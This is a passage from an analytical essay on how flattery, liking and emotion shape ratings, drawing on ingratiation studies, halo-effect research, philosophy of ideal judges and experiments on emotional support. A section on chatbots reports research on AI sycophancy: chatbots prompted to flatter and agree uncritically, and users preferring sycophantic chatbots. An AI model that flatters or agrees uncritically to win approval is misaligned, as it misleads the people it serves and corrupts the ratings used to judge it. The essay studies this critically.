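Laboratory studies found much larger effects of ingratiation than studies in real settings, where the average effect was negative. *Political Skills which Increase Income* reports that the setting no longer mattered significantly once Gordon took into account how transparent the ingratiation was. Perhaps colleagues who know each other well recognise ingratiation more easily than strangers in an experiment do. Poor performers may also ingratiate themselves more because they need to, which would make ingratiation look harmful in a workplace survey even if it helped each of them a little.

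A later meta-analysis, Peck and Levashina's *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (2017), found positive effects in real settings. It combined 18 articles covering 8,635 people. Tactics aimed at the other person, such as flattery, agreement and favours, correlated .17 with interview ratings and .25 with job performance ratings. Self-promotion correlated more strongly with interview ratings (.24) than with job performance ratings (.18, not statistically significant). Peck and Levashina's explanation is that an interviewer has little to check a boast against, while a supervisor has seen the work for months and may find repeated boasting irritating.

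These correlations are modest. At a correlation of .25, differences in ingratiation account for about 6% of the variation in ratings, and at .17, about 3%. The job performance figure comes from only four samples, one of which supplied more than 3,700 of the 4,113 people. The other three give a similar figure of .28, but include only 388 people in total.

The correlations also don't show how much of the effect is distortion. An employee who is good at pleasing a supervisor may also be good at pleasing customers, which is part of a salesperson's job. Peck and Levashina leave open whether such behaviour contaminates ratings or is relevant to the work.

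### Why targets and onlookers disagree

An onlooker hears the same compliment as its target but without the pleasure of being praised. Vonk proposes that people readily interpret praise of themselves in a way that suits them, while onlookers have no such reason to believe it and quickly notice that the speaker depends on the person being praised.

Peck and Levashina found a gap of this kind. All tactics together had a correlation of .27 with interview ratings when the person the applicant was trying to impress gave the rating. When an observer gave it, the correlation was .11, which was not statistically significant. For tactics focused on the person being impressed, such as flattery, the correlations were .21 and .09.

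Vanity cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was at least as large for self-promotion (.30 against .13), and an applicant who boasts about his sales record isn't praising the interviewer. Peck and Levashina suggest that having to ask questions, keep the conversation going and judge the answers all at once leaves interviewers less able to separate an applicant's qualifications from the impression he is trying to make. Both explanations may be right, but they imply different remedies. Having a second person ask the questions would help if the interviewer is overloaded, but an interviewer who has been flattered might still be too generous even with time to reflect.

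Onlookers' suspicion doesn't make them accurate. An employee who sincerely admires her boss looks much like one who wants a promotion, and a cynical colleague will misjudge her. An outside rater doesn't feel the pleasure of being complimented, but isn't always neutral about the compliment. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that people who watch someone else receive an apparently sincere compliment may consciously approve of the speaker while spontaneously comparing themselves with the person praised.

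Onlookers also judge the person who accepts the flattery. Rogers and colleagues examined how people see leaders who grant favours to flatterers, in seven main studies and six supplementary ones with 4,612 participants in all. Observers often concluded that such leaders had naively fallen for flattery. They thought these leaders less competent, felt less committed to them and considered their organisations less fair. The leaders did not always seem colder, and unfamiliar ones could seem warmer, presumably because granting a favour looks generous to someone who doesn't yet know the circumstances.

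Rogers and colleagues think that observers assume the leader hears the compliment as sceptically as they do. When a leader rewards flattery that seems obvious to observers, they conclude that the leader missed something a shrewder person would have noticed. They can be wrong, since the leader may see through the flattery and grant the favour for some other reason. The risk of looking foolish may still make leaders more careful in public, but someone rating a chatbot's answer alone at home doesn't face that risk.

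### Praise that people know is insincere

People can generally set aside a bad mood once they recognise its cause, but flattery seems harder to discount. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this in a 2010 paper, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*. In one study, according to HKUST, Sengupta's university in Hong Kong, they gave 55 students a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. They measured the students' immediate and more considered attitudes to the store, and three days later asked about their attitudes and buying intentions.

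The students had good reason to discount the praise, since a shop that compliments its customers obviously wants to sell them something. According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, the researchers concluded that flattery can leave a favourable spontaneous attitude even in people who have consciously corrected for it, and that this attitude influences what they do later more than the corrected one does. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, adds that the effect was stronger in students who had criticised themselves and weaker in those who had practised self-affirmation. This fits the idea that people accept flattery because they want to think well of themselves.

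With only 55 students, the study can't measure the size of the effect precisely. The store was also fictional, so the students had almost nothing else to base an opinion on. If the conclusion holds more generally, though, a warning about flattery might change the rating someone gives after careful thought but not the one they give at a glance.

Praise can influence people even when it comes from a computer. In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass asked 41 people to work on a task with a computer. Some received praise they believed reflected their performance, some received praise they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest received neutral feedback. Compared with neutral feedback, both kinds of praise left people feeling better and with a higher opinion of the computer. Even people who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance thought they had performed better.

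Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles repeated the comparison in 2004 with 158 students and found the same pattern only among those with more experience of computers. An effect that appears in one subgroup can easily arise by chance, so this is partial support at best. We can't infer much from either experiment about the size of the effect today, because computers then gave stock phrases, while a current system can praise the particular idea a user has just described.

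### Liking as signal or halo

Liking often develops without any flattery. A manager may like an employee because his reports are always right, or because he is funny at lunch. Her liking is evidence about his work in the first case, but if she gives his reports higher marks because she enjoys his jokes, her ratings show a halo effect.

Researchers on performance appraisal have disagreed for decades about whether liking more often distorts ratings or reflects real performance. Robert Cardy and Gregory Dobbins argued in 1986 that liking is an integral part of how people evaluate performance. In their experiments, people judged descriptions of performance less accurately when the people described also varied in how likeable they were. Joel Lefkowitz reviewed 24 studies in 2000 and found that supervisors often gave higher ratings to subordinates they liked, and that liking often went with a stronger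 halo effect and less accuracy. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Sutton and colleagues confirmed that liking and performance ratings are closely related, but argued that the relationship may largely reflect real differences in performance.

A correlation between liking and ratings cannot show whether liking distorts the ratings. Suppose the correlation between managers' liking for employees and their ratings of them is .5 at both a bakery and a bank. At the bakery, liking depends equally on good work and charm, while ratings depend equally on good work and chance. Liking doesn't influence the ratings, and the two correlate only because good work raises both. At the bank, liking depends on charm alone, and it inflates ratings that otherwise depend equally on good work and chance.

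Suppose a statistician tries to correct the ratings by subtracting whatever liking predicts. If work, charm and chance are unrelated, the correlation between ratings and actual work rises from .61 to .71 at the bank. At the bakery it falls from .71 to .41, because much of what the statistician removed was information about the work. Someone with only the liking scores and the ratings could not know which would happen.

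Knowing whether the liking or the good work came first doesn't show whether a rating is distorted either. *Political Skills which Increase Income* describes a theory of careers in which two equally talented employees start together and one happens to get a senior manager's attention, perhaps with a joke in a meeting. The manager gives her better training and assignments, and her advantage grows. After a year her work may really be better. A high rating would then be accurate even though charm was the original cause, and her colleague could fairly complain only about how the manager handed out opportunities.

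Experiments can separate the two explanations by keeping the work constant. If managers read identical reports and give higher marks when they like the supposed author, the difference must be a halo effect. Such a result would show that liking can distort ratings, but not how much of the liking in a real office comes from good work.

Another approach is to compare employees who perform equally well on some independent measure, such as sales. If a manager still gives higher ratings to the ones she likes, that may be halo, but she can also see things that sales figures leave out, such as who helps new colleagues. Following employees who move to a new manager would be more informative. Among employees with the same earlier sales, the old manager's liking might predict how well they do under someone who has never heard her opinion. If it does, her liking contained information that the sales figures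 lacked. If it doesn't, she was probably responding to charm, or to something about how she and the employee worked together.

In some jobs, being likeable is also part of doing the work well. A nurse may be better at reassuring patients because they like her, but their liking doesn't show whether she measures doses correctly. Plutarch compared flattery mixed with friendship to wild seeds mixed with wheat, which are so close in size that no sieve separates them. A single overall rating similarly mixes liking that reflects quality with liking that doesn't, and the two can't be separated from the score alone.

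### Empathy and sycophancy in chatbots

Sycophancy in AI systems is hard to measure in conversations about a quarrel or a bad week at work, because these often have no agreed right answer. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (*The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 2026) therefore asked people to rate how a chatbot behaved.

The researchers developed the scale with 877 participants in three samples. In the second and third studies, each participant read a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The researchers had instructed some chatbots to be agreeable and flattering, and others to challenge the user's view. The final scale has eight items in three groups. Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint and rarely disagreeing or questioning assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor. Excitement covers enthusiasm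 about the conversation and about engaging with the user.

The scale measures what a chatbot appears to do, not why. The researchers also tried items about sincerity but dropped them because they fitted poorly with the rest. Measuring only apparent behaviour avoids the question of whether a chatbot has motives, but the scale can't separate sycophancy from justified agreement, so a chatbot that supports a user who is right may score high on uncritical agreement.

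Participants who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, with correlations of .32 and .24 in the two studies. Rehani and colleagues warn that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic. But when they analyzed each group of items separately, obsequiousness, which includes the flattery item, had almost no correlation with empathy (.09 and −.06). The link came from agreement (.34 in both studies) and excitement (.45 in both), so a chatbot could perhaps seem empathetic without flattering anyone.

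Participants who saw more excitement in a chatbot trusted it more, thought its information better and were more willing to use it (correlations of roughly .25 to .3). Those who saw more obsequiousness trusted it less (−.26 and −.34) and thought its information worse (−.27 and −.33). Agreement had almost no relationship with either judgment. But the same person gave all the ratings for a conversation, so halo may account for some of these correlations. A participant who liked a chatbot might call its manner enthusiastic, while one who disliked it might call the same manner eager to please.

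Rehani and colleagues also had three AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and all three reliably distinguished the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones. But the models' ratings did not fully match people's. In the second study, human raters gave the flattering chatbots 3.93 out of 5 for excitement and the challenging ones 3.51, while GPT-4 gave them 4.92 and 2.76. Perhaps GPT-4's overall impression of each chatbot influenced its rating on every item, which would be a halo effect.

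The human participants were reading other people's conversations. Rehani and colleagues suspect that people notice flattery less when they are the ones being flattered, because a chatbot that agrees with them just seems right. If so, users may be much less put off by obsequiousness than these participants were. Rehani and colleagues cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which people preferred talking to sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. That result doesn't show whether people would also have preferred sycophantic chatbots to friendly, enthusiastic ones that were willing to disagree.

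## Which feelings a suitable judge may keep

Any account of a suitable judge has to say which feelings the judge may keep. An examiner should ignore the pleasure of being flattered when marking an essay, but a critic could hardly review a comedian while ignoring all amusement. A judge might exclude every feeling, keep whatever feelings are typical, or keep only those with a relevant cause. Philosophers have mostly tested these rules on beauty and morality, but the rules also apply to ratings.

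### Hume's judge and normal conditions

Hume argued in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the Standard of Taste* that beauty belongs to people's feelings and not to objects, but that some people's feelings are a better guide than others'. He compared judging a poem to an experiment, which misleads unless the conditions are right. The reader needs a serene mind, collected thoughts and proper attention to the poem, just as a person judging flavours must be free of fever and a person judging colours must be free of jaundice, which was then supposed to make everything look yellow.

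Hume's conditions let the reader feel what the poem evokes by quieting the reader's other feelings. They also exclude some feelings about the author, since a critic who is the poet's friend or rival must try to forget that relationship and judge as "a man in general".

Which feelings matter also depends on what a work is for. Hume says that oratory aims to persuade, history to instruct and poetry to please. An orator facing a hostile crowd must first win its goodwill, and a later critic must imagine being in that crowd to judge the speech fairly. The crowd's growing fondness for the speaker is therefore a sign of good oratory, but not of a wise proposal.

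Hume accepted some differences in taste. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard shows that he was wrong at any age. Two suitable judges can therefore disagree, and the average of their ratings may match neither judge's taste.

Modern philosophers have turned this picture into a general theory. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses analyses of value in terms of the favourable attitudes people would take under suitable conditions. Lewis proposes that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This leaves open who "we" are and which conditions are ideal. For Lewis, the ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which requires vivid imagining rather than detachment.

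The normal conditions for judging a response-dependent quality need a substantive description. Yates (2008) shows in *Response-Dependence* that if "normal" means "whatever leads people to judge correctly", then even a square table counts as square by definition whenever suitable people judge it so, and nothing separates squareness from redness. For the same reason, a rule about feelings can't just be that judges should keep the ones that lead to the right rating.

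A definition of normal conditions also has to cover missing feelings. Smith and colleagues quote Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can leave a person seeing all the good to be gained and yet not wanting it. A depressed reader may recognise that a novel is well made but still give it two stars because nothing pleases him that week. His rating needs correcting as much as a cheerful reader's five stars do.

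### Excluding every feeling

Roderick Firth proposed the best-known ideal judge in 1952. His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human. Firth held that whether an act is right depends on how this observer would react to it. By "dispassionate" he meant free of emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy or personal hatred. A rule that excludes every feeling therefore goes further than he did, though one of his arguments can be used to support it.

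Firth, quoted in Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018), accepted that love and compassion make someone a better person but doubted that they make anyone a better judge. To him, their value to a judge seemed to lie in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. A compassionate magistrate, for instance, may take the trouble to learn what a defendant has been through, but compassion would not improve the judgment of an observer who already knows everything and favours nobody.

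This is persuasive when feeling is only a way to get information. An engineer doesn't need to feel anything about a bridge to inspect it. Comedy and comfort are different because the comedian and the letter-writer are trying to produce a feeling. Someone who knew every fact about a joke's wording and timing, but had never been amused, couldn't use her own amusement to judge it.

She could still count other people's laughs, which is probably the best defence of the rule. But the same problem then arises with the audience, because she would have to decide whether to count laughs from a drunk or from the comedian's mother. Johnston adds in later work that a person who has never been moved by the particular ways in which things are charming or beautiful is ignorant of those values. He thinks a cool appraisal is sometimes the fitting response, so he doesn't require judges to be in turmoil. Wedgwood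 (2001), in *Sensing values?*, doubts Johnston's further claim that people literally sense value through feeling, but allows that feelings may reveal it.

Even in ethics, a judge with too little feeling causes trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describing an impartial person by the emotions they lack risks making them seem impersonal or even indifferent. Firth himself said that his ideal observer was partly a description of God. Ben-Moshe argues in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that this observer is so remote from human beings that it's unclear how we could know its reactions or why they should move us.

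Campbell leaves the observer one feeling, an impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures, and removes everything that this care and sound reasoning don't require. Otherwise the observer might happen to want everyone to raise their left arm at 4.23 on a Tuesday afternoon, which would make doing so valuable. This is a good argument for removing stray feelings, but benevolence alone would not equip anyone to judge comedy. A benevolent observer could be delighted that an audience was enjoying itself without finding anything funny.

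### Keeping whatever is typical

A second approach defines a suitable judge statistically, as an ordinary person in ordinary circumstances. Its main advantage is that nobody has to decide which jokes are funny before deciding whose laughter counts, since a survey can show what most people feel. The rule also handles many easy cases, because it excludes reactions caused by a fever, a private grudge or a phobia.

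Most people enjoy praise, so the pleasure of being flattered is typical. If a suitable judge may keep any typical feeling, an essay that thanked its examiner would be better than the same essay without the thanks.

A defender could restrict the rule to typical onlookers, who are usually less impressed by a compliment than its target is. That would remove much of the effect of flattery, but also the effect of a condolence letter, because a few lines about a woman's dead father may comfort her greatly and leave a stranger unmoved.

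Adam Smith's impartial spectator lets us keep the onlooker without losing the comfort. As Ben-Moshe explains, Smith's spectator imagines being in another person's situation and approves of that person's feeling if it matches what the spectator then feels. A spectator could therefore feel some of the woman's grief, and some of her relief on reading the letter. He could presumably also enjoy a compliment on someone else's behalf. Smith thought people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, which leads them to look beyond the biased people around them and imagine a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter. False praise would not fool this bystander, but he is no longer a typical person. True praise also remains a problem, because even a deserved compliment to the examiner doesn't improve the essay's argument.

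People's typical feelings can also change. Yates discusses the possibility that cruelty to animals might start to win moral approval overnight. Simon Blackburn says of such cases that everyone would have deteriorated and cruelty would still be impermissible. One remedy is to tie the standard permanently to people as they actually are, so that the approval of their corrupted descendants would not count.

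Peter Railton objected that this makes us too sure of our own responses. In Yates's simplified version of his example, people of the future reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, from whom he was cloned, and with Bill, whose conversation he would enjoy more. Neither Ed nor Ethan knows that they are related. Judged by our present responses, it might be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, but from Ed's own point of view Bill seems the better choice. Railton concluded that "good" works more like "bitter" than like "red", since what is bitter to one group may be sweet to another.

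It is easy to accept that a joke can be funny to one audience and not another, and Hume observed that comedies rarely appeal to people of other eras and nations. It is much harder to accept that cruelty would be good for any population that approved of it. Ben-Moshe raises a related worry about ordinary agreement within a society. Slaveholders who try to be fair to "all concerned" may think only of other slaveholders, so he wants a spectator who considers everyone affected. Fixing the standard to present-day raters has the same weakness, because if they are too fond of compliments, the standard will favor compliments too much.

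### Keeping feelings with a relevant cause

The remaining rule is that a judge should keep a feeling if the features that determine quality caused it. Under this rule, a judge may keep laughter at a joke's timing, but not a good mood caused by sunshine. The rule also excludes an examiner's pleasure at being thanked, so it is stricter than keeping all integral affect, which is any feeling caused by the thing being judged.

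Critics can object that the rule is circular. If a joke is funny because suitable people laugh at it, and people are suitable if they laugh at the features that make it funny, then nobody can tell who is suitable without first knowing what is funny.

Some circular definitions are harmless. Yates points out that "a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions" uses the word "red" twice, yet we still learn something from it about how redness is connected with looking. But a circular instruction is little help to a rater. If she were told to laugh only at what is really funny, she would be no better able to tell what is funny.

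Hume's appeal to purpose is more useful. The man who asked whether to apologise to his sister wanted to know what he owed her. What he said at dinner is relevant to that question, unlike a compliment to his sensitivity. We can see this before deciding whether he should apologise, so we can use the rule to separate the relevant causes of his relief from the irrelevant ones without assuming the answer to his question.

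Disagreement can also reveal irrelevant causes. On Philip Pettit's account, which Yates summarises, people who disagree about a colour hold back their judgments and look for whatever produces the disagreement, such as odd lighting. They treat conditions that reliably produce disagreement as abnormal and those that remain as normal. Raters who disagree could likewise learn that a compliment affects its target more than a bystander. But the process starts only when people disagree, so if every rater enjoys the same compliment equally, nobody has a reason to look for its influence.

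An experiment can supply the missing case, in which the examiner is pleased but the essay is weak. If the student's thanks are moved into a much weaker essay, they will still please the examiner, even without the good argument. So if the thanks raise the mark, they can do so for an essay of any quality.

This test works less well when a feature can't be moved. An audience may love a joke when a charming comedian tells it and not laugh when a dull one does. Her charm should count if they are judging the show, but not if they are judging the written joke. Their laughter doesn't show which of these they ought to be judging. The charge of circularity can therefore be answered only after someone has decided what the rating is for, based on something other than the raters' feelings.

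### When the item changes its judge

Suppose someone takes a pill that makes her like whatever she reads next. She reads a dull essay and loves it. She is sincere, and she can point to the sentences she enjoyed.

In his discussion of dispositions in *How to Speak of the Colors*, Johnston (1992) calls this kind of interference mimicking, where something outside the object and the test conditions causes the expected result. In his example, a gold chalice offends an angel, who decides to shatter it if anyone drops it. The chalice would break when dropped, but it isn't fragile, because the angel would break it. A fragile object has intrinsic features that would make it break, "oddities aside". The pill likewise produces the effect a good essay would have, so that effect doesn't count in the essay's favor.

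The case is harder if the essay itself has the drug's effect. Suppose a pamphlet's rhythm lulls readers into liking everything in front of them, including the pamphlet. Johnston's definition of mimicking doesn't apply, because nothing outside the pamphlet interferes. Flattery is a milder example. A reader who has just been told that only discerning people will follow the next argument may become less willing to find fault with it.

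This kind of problem can defeat any definition of what a thing is like now in terms of what would happen under some test. In 1978 Robert Shope called the mistake the conditional fallacy. It arises when carrying out the test would change the thing being defined. Johnston's example is a shy chameleon that is green as it sits in the dark, but blushes bright red whenever someone is about to look at it. It is green, yet it would not look green to anyone who looked. He notes that rhodopsin, a chemical in the human retina, is similar. It is crimson in near darkness, but light bright enough for good viewing bleaches it until it turns yellow and then transparent.

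With ratings, the test may change the judge instead. Hume wanted a serene reader, but the grieving woman is not serene. If she were, she would have no distress for the condolence letter to ease. If we rated the letter by how well it would comfort her if she were calm, we would therefore fail an excellent letter. The pill causes the opposite error, since it creates the approval that the test was supposed to detect.

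Being changed by an item should not always disqualify a judge. Hume thought that practice makes a person's feelings more exact, that a first reading is too hurried to trust, and that some showy writing pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. Readers may need 300 pages of a difficult novel to learn how to enjoy it, and those who finish it may be better judges than those who gave up.

One difference between learning and the pill is that the pill leaves the judge unable to tell things apart. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. One praises it but detects a hint of leather, and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. The woman who took the pill would have praised the wine with or without the key. Suppose she would normally like 8 of 20 essays. After the pill she will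 like whichever one she reads next, so we can't learn which essay it was from the fact that she liked it. A year of practice might also change which essays she liked, but she would still like some and not others.

This test can expose the pill, but passing it doesn't prove that a change was an improvement, because a literary clique might train its members to detect tiny differences that don't matter to anyone else.

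### Asking an unaltered adviser

A better question may be what someone unaltered would want for the altered reader. Michael Smith distinguished two ways of consulting an ideal version of oneself. On the example model, a person should do what their ideal self would do. On the advice model, they should do what their ideal self would want them to do, given how they actually are.

Smith adapts an example from Gary Watson in which a man has just lost badly at squash and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly calm version of him would walk across the court and shake hands. But the real man might lash out if he got that close, so the calm version would advise him to leave. Railton had earlier used a similar adviser in his example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the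 real one to want clear fluids instead.

The advice model handles both the condolence letter and the pill well. The grieving woman wouldn't need the letter if she were calm, but her calm self, knowing how she feels now, could want her to receive it. If 1,000 people took the pill and then all said they loved the pamphlet, their agreement would show only that the pill works. An adviser who hasn't taken the pill has no such reason to praise the pamphlet.

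However, an unaltered adviser may lack relevant experience. Someone who has never listened to jazz is poorly placed to say whether acquiring a taste for it would be good, and Johnston's point about people who have never been moved applies to advisers too. The adviser should therefore have the experience that makes a judge more discriminating and lack only the change in question. That experience and the change are easy to tell apart when the change comes from a pill, but much harder when it comes from, say, a year among admirers of a particular poet.

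An appeal to an ideal adviser must also explain why the adviser's wishes should carry authority. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Smith tried to explain how reason can criticise what people want for its own sake. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he says that this answer was wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. There is also a practical problem, because nobody can interview an ideal adviser. The nearest substitutes are people who haven't read the pamphlet, or the same reader after the pill has worn off.

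### When approving is beneficial

A further difficulty is that advisers might want a person to approve of something because approving would do good. Suppose a traveller is stuck at an airport for nine hours with nothing to read but a dull magazine. A kind adviser might well recommend a harmless pill that would make the traveller enjoy it, because the afternoon would then be pleasant even though the magazine would be no better.

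Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. In 2004 Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discussed a demon who will punish anyone who doesn't admire him. The threat gives people an excellent reason to admire the demon but doesn't make him admirable. In 2000 Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson described the reverse mistake, which is to conclude that a cruel joke isn't funny because it can be wrong to laugh at it.

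Counting only reasons that concern the thing itself would not exclude the demon's threat, which is a fact about the demon, or the student's thanks, which are part of the essay. Another proposal is to count a feature as a reason only if the person admires the thing for that feature. The threat would then be the wrong kind of reason for someone who hoped to escape punishment by admiring the demon's voice, because the threat is not part of what she admires. But the threat could still pass this test if the demon demanded admiration for the threat itself.

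Derek Parfit and others argue instead that the threat gives people a reason to want to admire the demon, or to try to, but no reason to admire him. This fits ordinary experience, since an offer of £100 can make someone laugh aloud at a dull joke but can't make the joke amusing. Ratings are easier to influence this way than feelings. Choosing a score is an action that people can do for any reason, so someone could easily give the joke five stars in return for the £100.

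Being comforted by a condolence letter is different from approving of it, so comfort is not the exception it appears to be. The letter is meant to comfort, so if the woman who receives it feels less alone, that benefit is a merit of the letter. The fact that five stars would please the friend who wrote it is a reason to give that rating, but it isn't a merit of the letter.

### Five cases

The table applies the rules to five feelings. A student cheered up by sunny weather rates a lecturer. An audience laughs at a comedian. The grieving woman feels relief on reading a condolence letter. A novice is pleased when feedback on her essay opens with praise, and then rates the feedback. A reader who has taken the pill enjoys a dull essay.

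| Feeling | Exclude every feeling | Keep typical feelings | Keep feelings with a relevant cause | Ask an unaltered adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny-day cheerfulness | Discard | Keep, if sunshine cheers most people | Discard | Discard |
| The audience's laughter | Discard, leaving little to judge | Keep | Keep laughter at the act, not laughter due to drink | Keep, if the adviser has a sense of humour |
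| Relief at the condolence letter | Discard, leaving little to judge | Keep | Keep as a sign of comfort, not of truth | Keep, unless the comfort will do harm later |
| The novice's pleasure at praise | Discard | Keep | Discard for accuracy, keep for encouragement | Keep if it helps her to go on writing without misleading her |
| Enjoyment due to the pill | Discard | Discard, unless everyone takes the pill | Discard | Discard as a sign of quality, though the pill may be worth taking |

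Hardly anyone would defend the sunny-day rating as a measure of teaching, or the pill-taker's enjoyment as a measure of the essay. Most people also agree that laughter counts in favour of a comedian and relief in favour of a condolence letter. Neither rule works for every kind of rating, because excluding every feeling would rule out the laughter and the relief, while keeping typical feelings can let in the good mood caused by a sunny day.

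The comedian's case is disputed when it is unclear what made the audience laugh. People laugh more when those around them are laughing. That might be a distortion if the audience is rating the jokes, but many would call it part of a good night out. The letter's case is disputed when the comfort depends on a falsehood. If the woman feels better only because her friend wrongly assured her that the hospital could have done nothing more, some would say the letter was good because it comforted her. Others would say the comfort counts for less because she would reject it if she knew the truth.

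The novice's case is the most disputed. Her pleasure isn't evidence that the comments on her essay are accurate. Whether it counts in the feedback's favour depends on whether the feedback was also meant to encourage her, and teachers disagree about how much accuracy to give up for encouragement. Her pleasure may also affect how well she judges the feedback. If the praise gives her the confidence to read the criticisms carefully, she may judge them more accurately than she would in a neutral state, but if it convinces her that she has little left to learn, she may skip them and give five stars anyway.

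## Emotional support: when feeling better is part of the point

Comfort is the clearest case in which a rater's feelings belong in the rating. Someone who turns to a friend after a death usually wants to hurt less and to feel that the friend understands, and both can happen only in her own experience. It is hard to see how a condolence letter could be excellent comfort if it left its reader as miserable and alone as before. Her approval therefore seems to be part of what makes the comfort good, rather than just evidence that it is.

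That argument holds for only some of what people want from support. The woman whose father died may want relief tonight. She may also want to feel closer to the friend who wrote to her, and to recover enough that in six months she can think about the hospital without going over every hour of it.

For relief, the argument holds. If she feels better, she has had relief, and an honest rating reports the very thing she wanted.

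She can only partly judge how close they are. She knows best whether she feels close to her friend and feels understood, but he may have copied the letter from a website, and then she would feel understood when she isn't. People disagree about how much that feeling is worth if it's mistaken, and the question matters in practice now that AI systems write comforting messages.

Tonight she can report directly whether the letter brought her relief, but her opinion of it can only be evidence of whether she will recover. In six months, her feelings will determine whether she has recovered, so she could report that just as directly. However, people mostly rate a conversation soon after it ends, and those ratings are a good sign of recovery only if what pleases people at the time also helps them later.

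### Why talking feels like recovering

According to *Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012), people talk to someone about 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences, and most believe that talking makes the feeling fade. Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain, repeatedly looked for this effect without finding it. *The Social Sharing of Emotions in Interpersonal and in Collective Situations*, by Rimé, Paez and colleagues, describes experiments in which some people talked at length about the most upsetting event of their lives and others talked about something unemotional. Talking about the event did not make the memory less upsetting, but the people who did so said it had done them good by helping them put their thoughts in order and by comforting them.

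The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. After disasters, counsellors often gather survivors in groups to describe what they went through, which is called psychological debriefing. Reviews of controlled trials concluded that debriefing does not reduce symptoms of trauma, and some studies found that it did harm. But participants generally called it useful, so anyone judging it by their feedback would have thought it worked.

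Rimé argues that an event keeps hurting as long as it blocks something the person wants, contradicts her beliefs about the world, or means to her what it meant at first. Telling the story to a sympathetic friend changes none of these. It revives the feeling, but it also brings attention and affection, which ease the insecurity that came with the event. She then mistakes feeling better for progress with the event itself, which Nils and Rimé call a misattribution. This mistake is harder to catch than the influence of sunny weather, because the conversation really did make her feel better.

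### Warm listeners and reframing listeners

Nils and Rimé tested this account with 89 people, each of whom came to the laboratory with a psychology student who was a friend, partner or sibling. The participant watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film alone. It showed scenes from Nazi concentration camps, the mistreatment of animals at livestock markets, and two teenagers describing being forced into prostitution as children. Meanwhile, the student read instructions for the five-to-ten-minute conversation that would follow.

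Some students were told to be warm, by listening and expressing sympathy, and others to stay emotionally neutral. About half of each group were also told to reframe the film. These students pointed out that such footage had led to tougher laws and closed the markets, that Nazis had stood trial at Nuremberg, and that human beings also find vaccines and help the homeless. The rest were told to give no opinion. The participants answered questionnaires straight after the conversation. Two days later, 81 of them came back, watched the film again and answered questionnaires again.

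In the table of average scores, each participant counts once under warmth and once under reframing.

| Measure | Warm | Neutral | Reframing | No reframing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, straight after talking (1–10) | 7.01 | 6.23 | 6.17 | 7.10 |
| Closeness to the listener, straight after (1–7) | 6.46 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.18 |
| Loneliness, straight after (20–100) | 30.60 | 35.09 | 32.36 | 33.29 |
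| Upset by the film, two days later (1–10) | 6.61 | 6.16 | 5.70 | 7.08 |
| Benefit they saw in the conversation, two days later (1–7) | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.43 | 4.09 |

Warm listeners made people feel closer to them and less lonely, but more upset by the film. Warmth did not help people recover from the film, but reframing it made them less upset, and that difference was larger two days later, after they had watched it again. By then the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, so there was about a 66% chance that a randomly chosen person whose listener had reframed the film would be less upset than one whose listener had not.

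The last row shows what a feedback form would have recorded. It averages people's answers about whether the conversation had made them feel better, changed their perspective and reduced their negative feelings. Warmth had not changed people's perspective or reduced their negative feelings, yet those with warm listeners reported more benefit (4.51 against 3.96), a difference just short of statistical significance. Reframing had done both, but it raised the reported benefit by only a third of a point, which chance could easily explain. A sample of 81 people is too small to be sure that the ratings responded more to warmth than to reframing.

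The loneliness result is also uncertain. Nils and Rimé predicted that the effect of warmth would vanish within two days, and by then the difference was no longer significant. But the gap was still three-quarters of its original size, with people who had warm listeners scoring about 31.6 and the others about 35.0. Since they measured loneliness only after the conversation, perhaps the people with warm listeners were a little less lonely to begin with. The gap in closeness shrank more, from half a point to less than a fifth of a point.

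A more basic worry is that the listeners who reframed had good news to share. Learning that a cruel market has closed is a reason to be less upset by footage of it, and most bereaved people will never hear anything comparable. The reframing also left people with a better opinion of human nature, which may be part of why they felt better, but this doesn't show that the opinion was more accurate.

An earlier experiment, reported in 2004 by Stephen Lepore and three colleagues, gives the result some support. In it, 261 female students in the United States and Spain watched a dramatised gang rape on two separate days. After the first viewing, some talked to a listener who validated their reactions, some talked to a listener who challenged them with a more hopeful view, some talked alone, and some did not talk. The students with the challenging listener adjusted best. According to Nils and Rimé's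 summary, only those students recovered better than the ones who had not talked, although Lepore and his colleagues reported modest benefits from validation.

### Equal ratings and unequal distress

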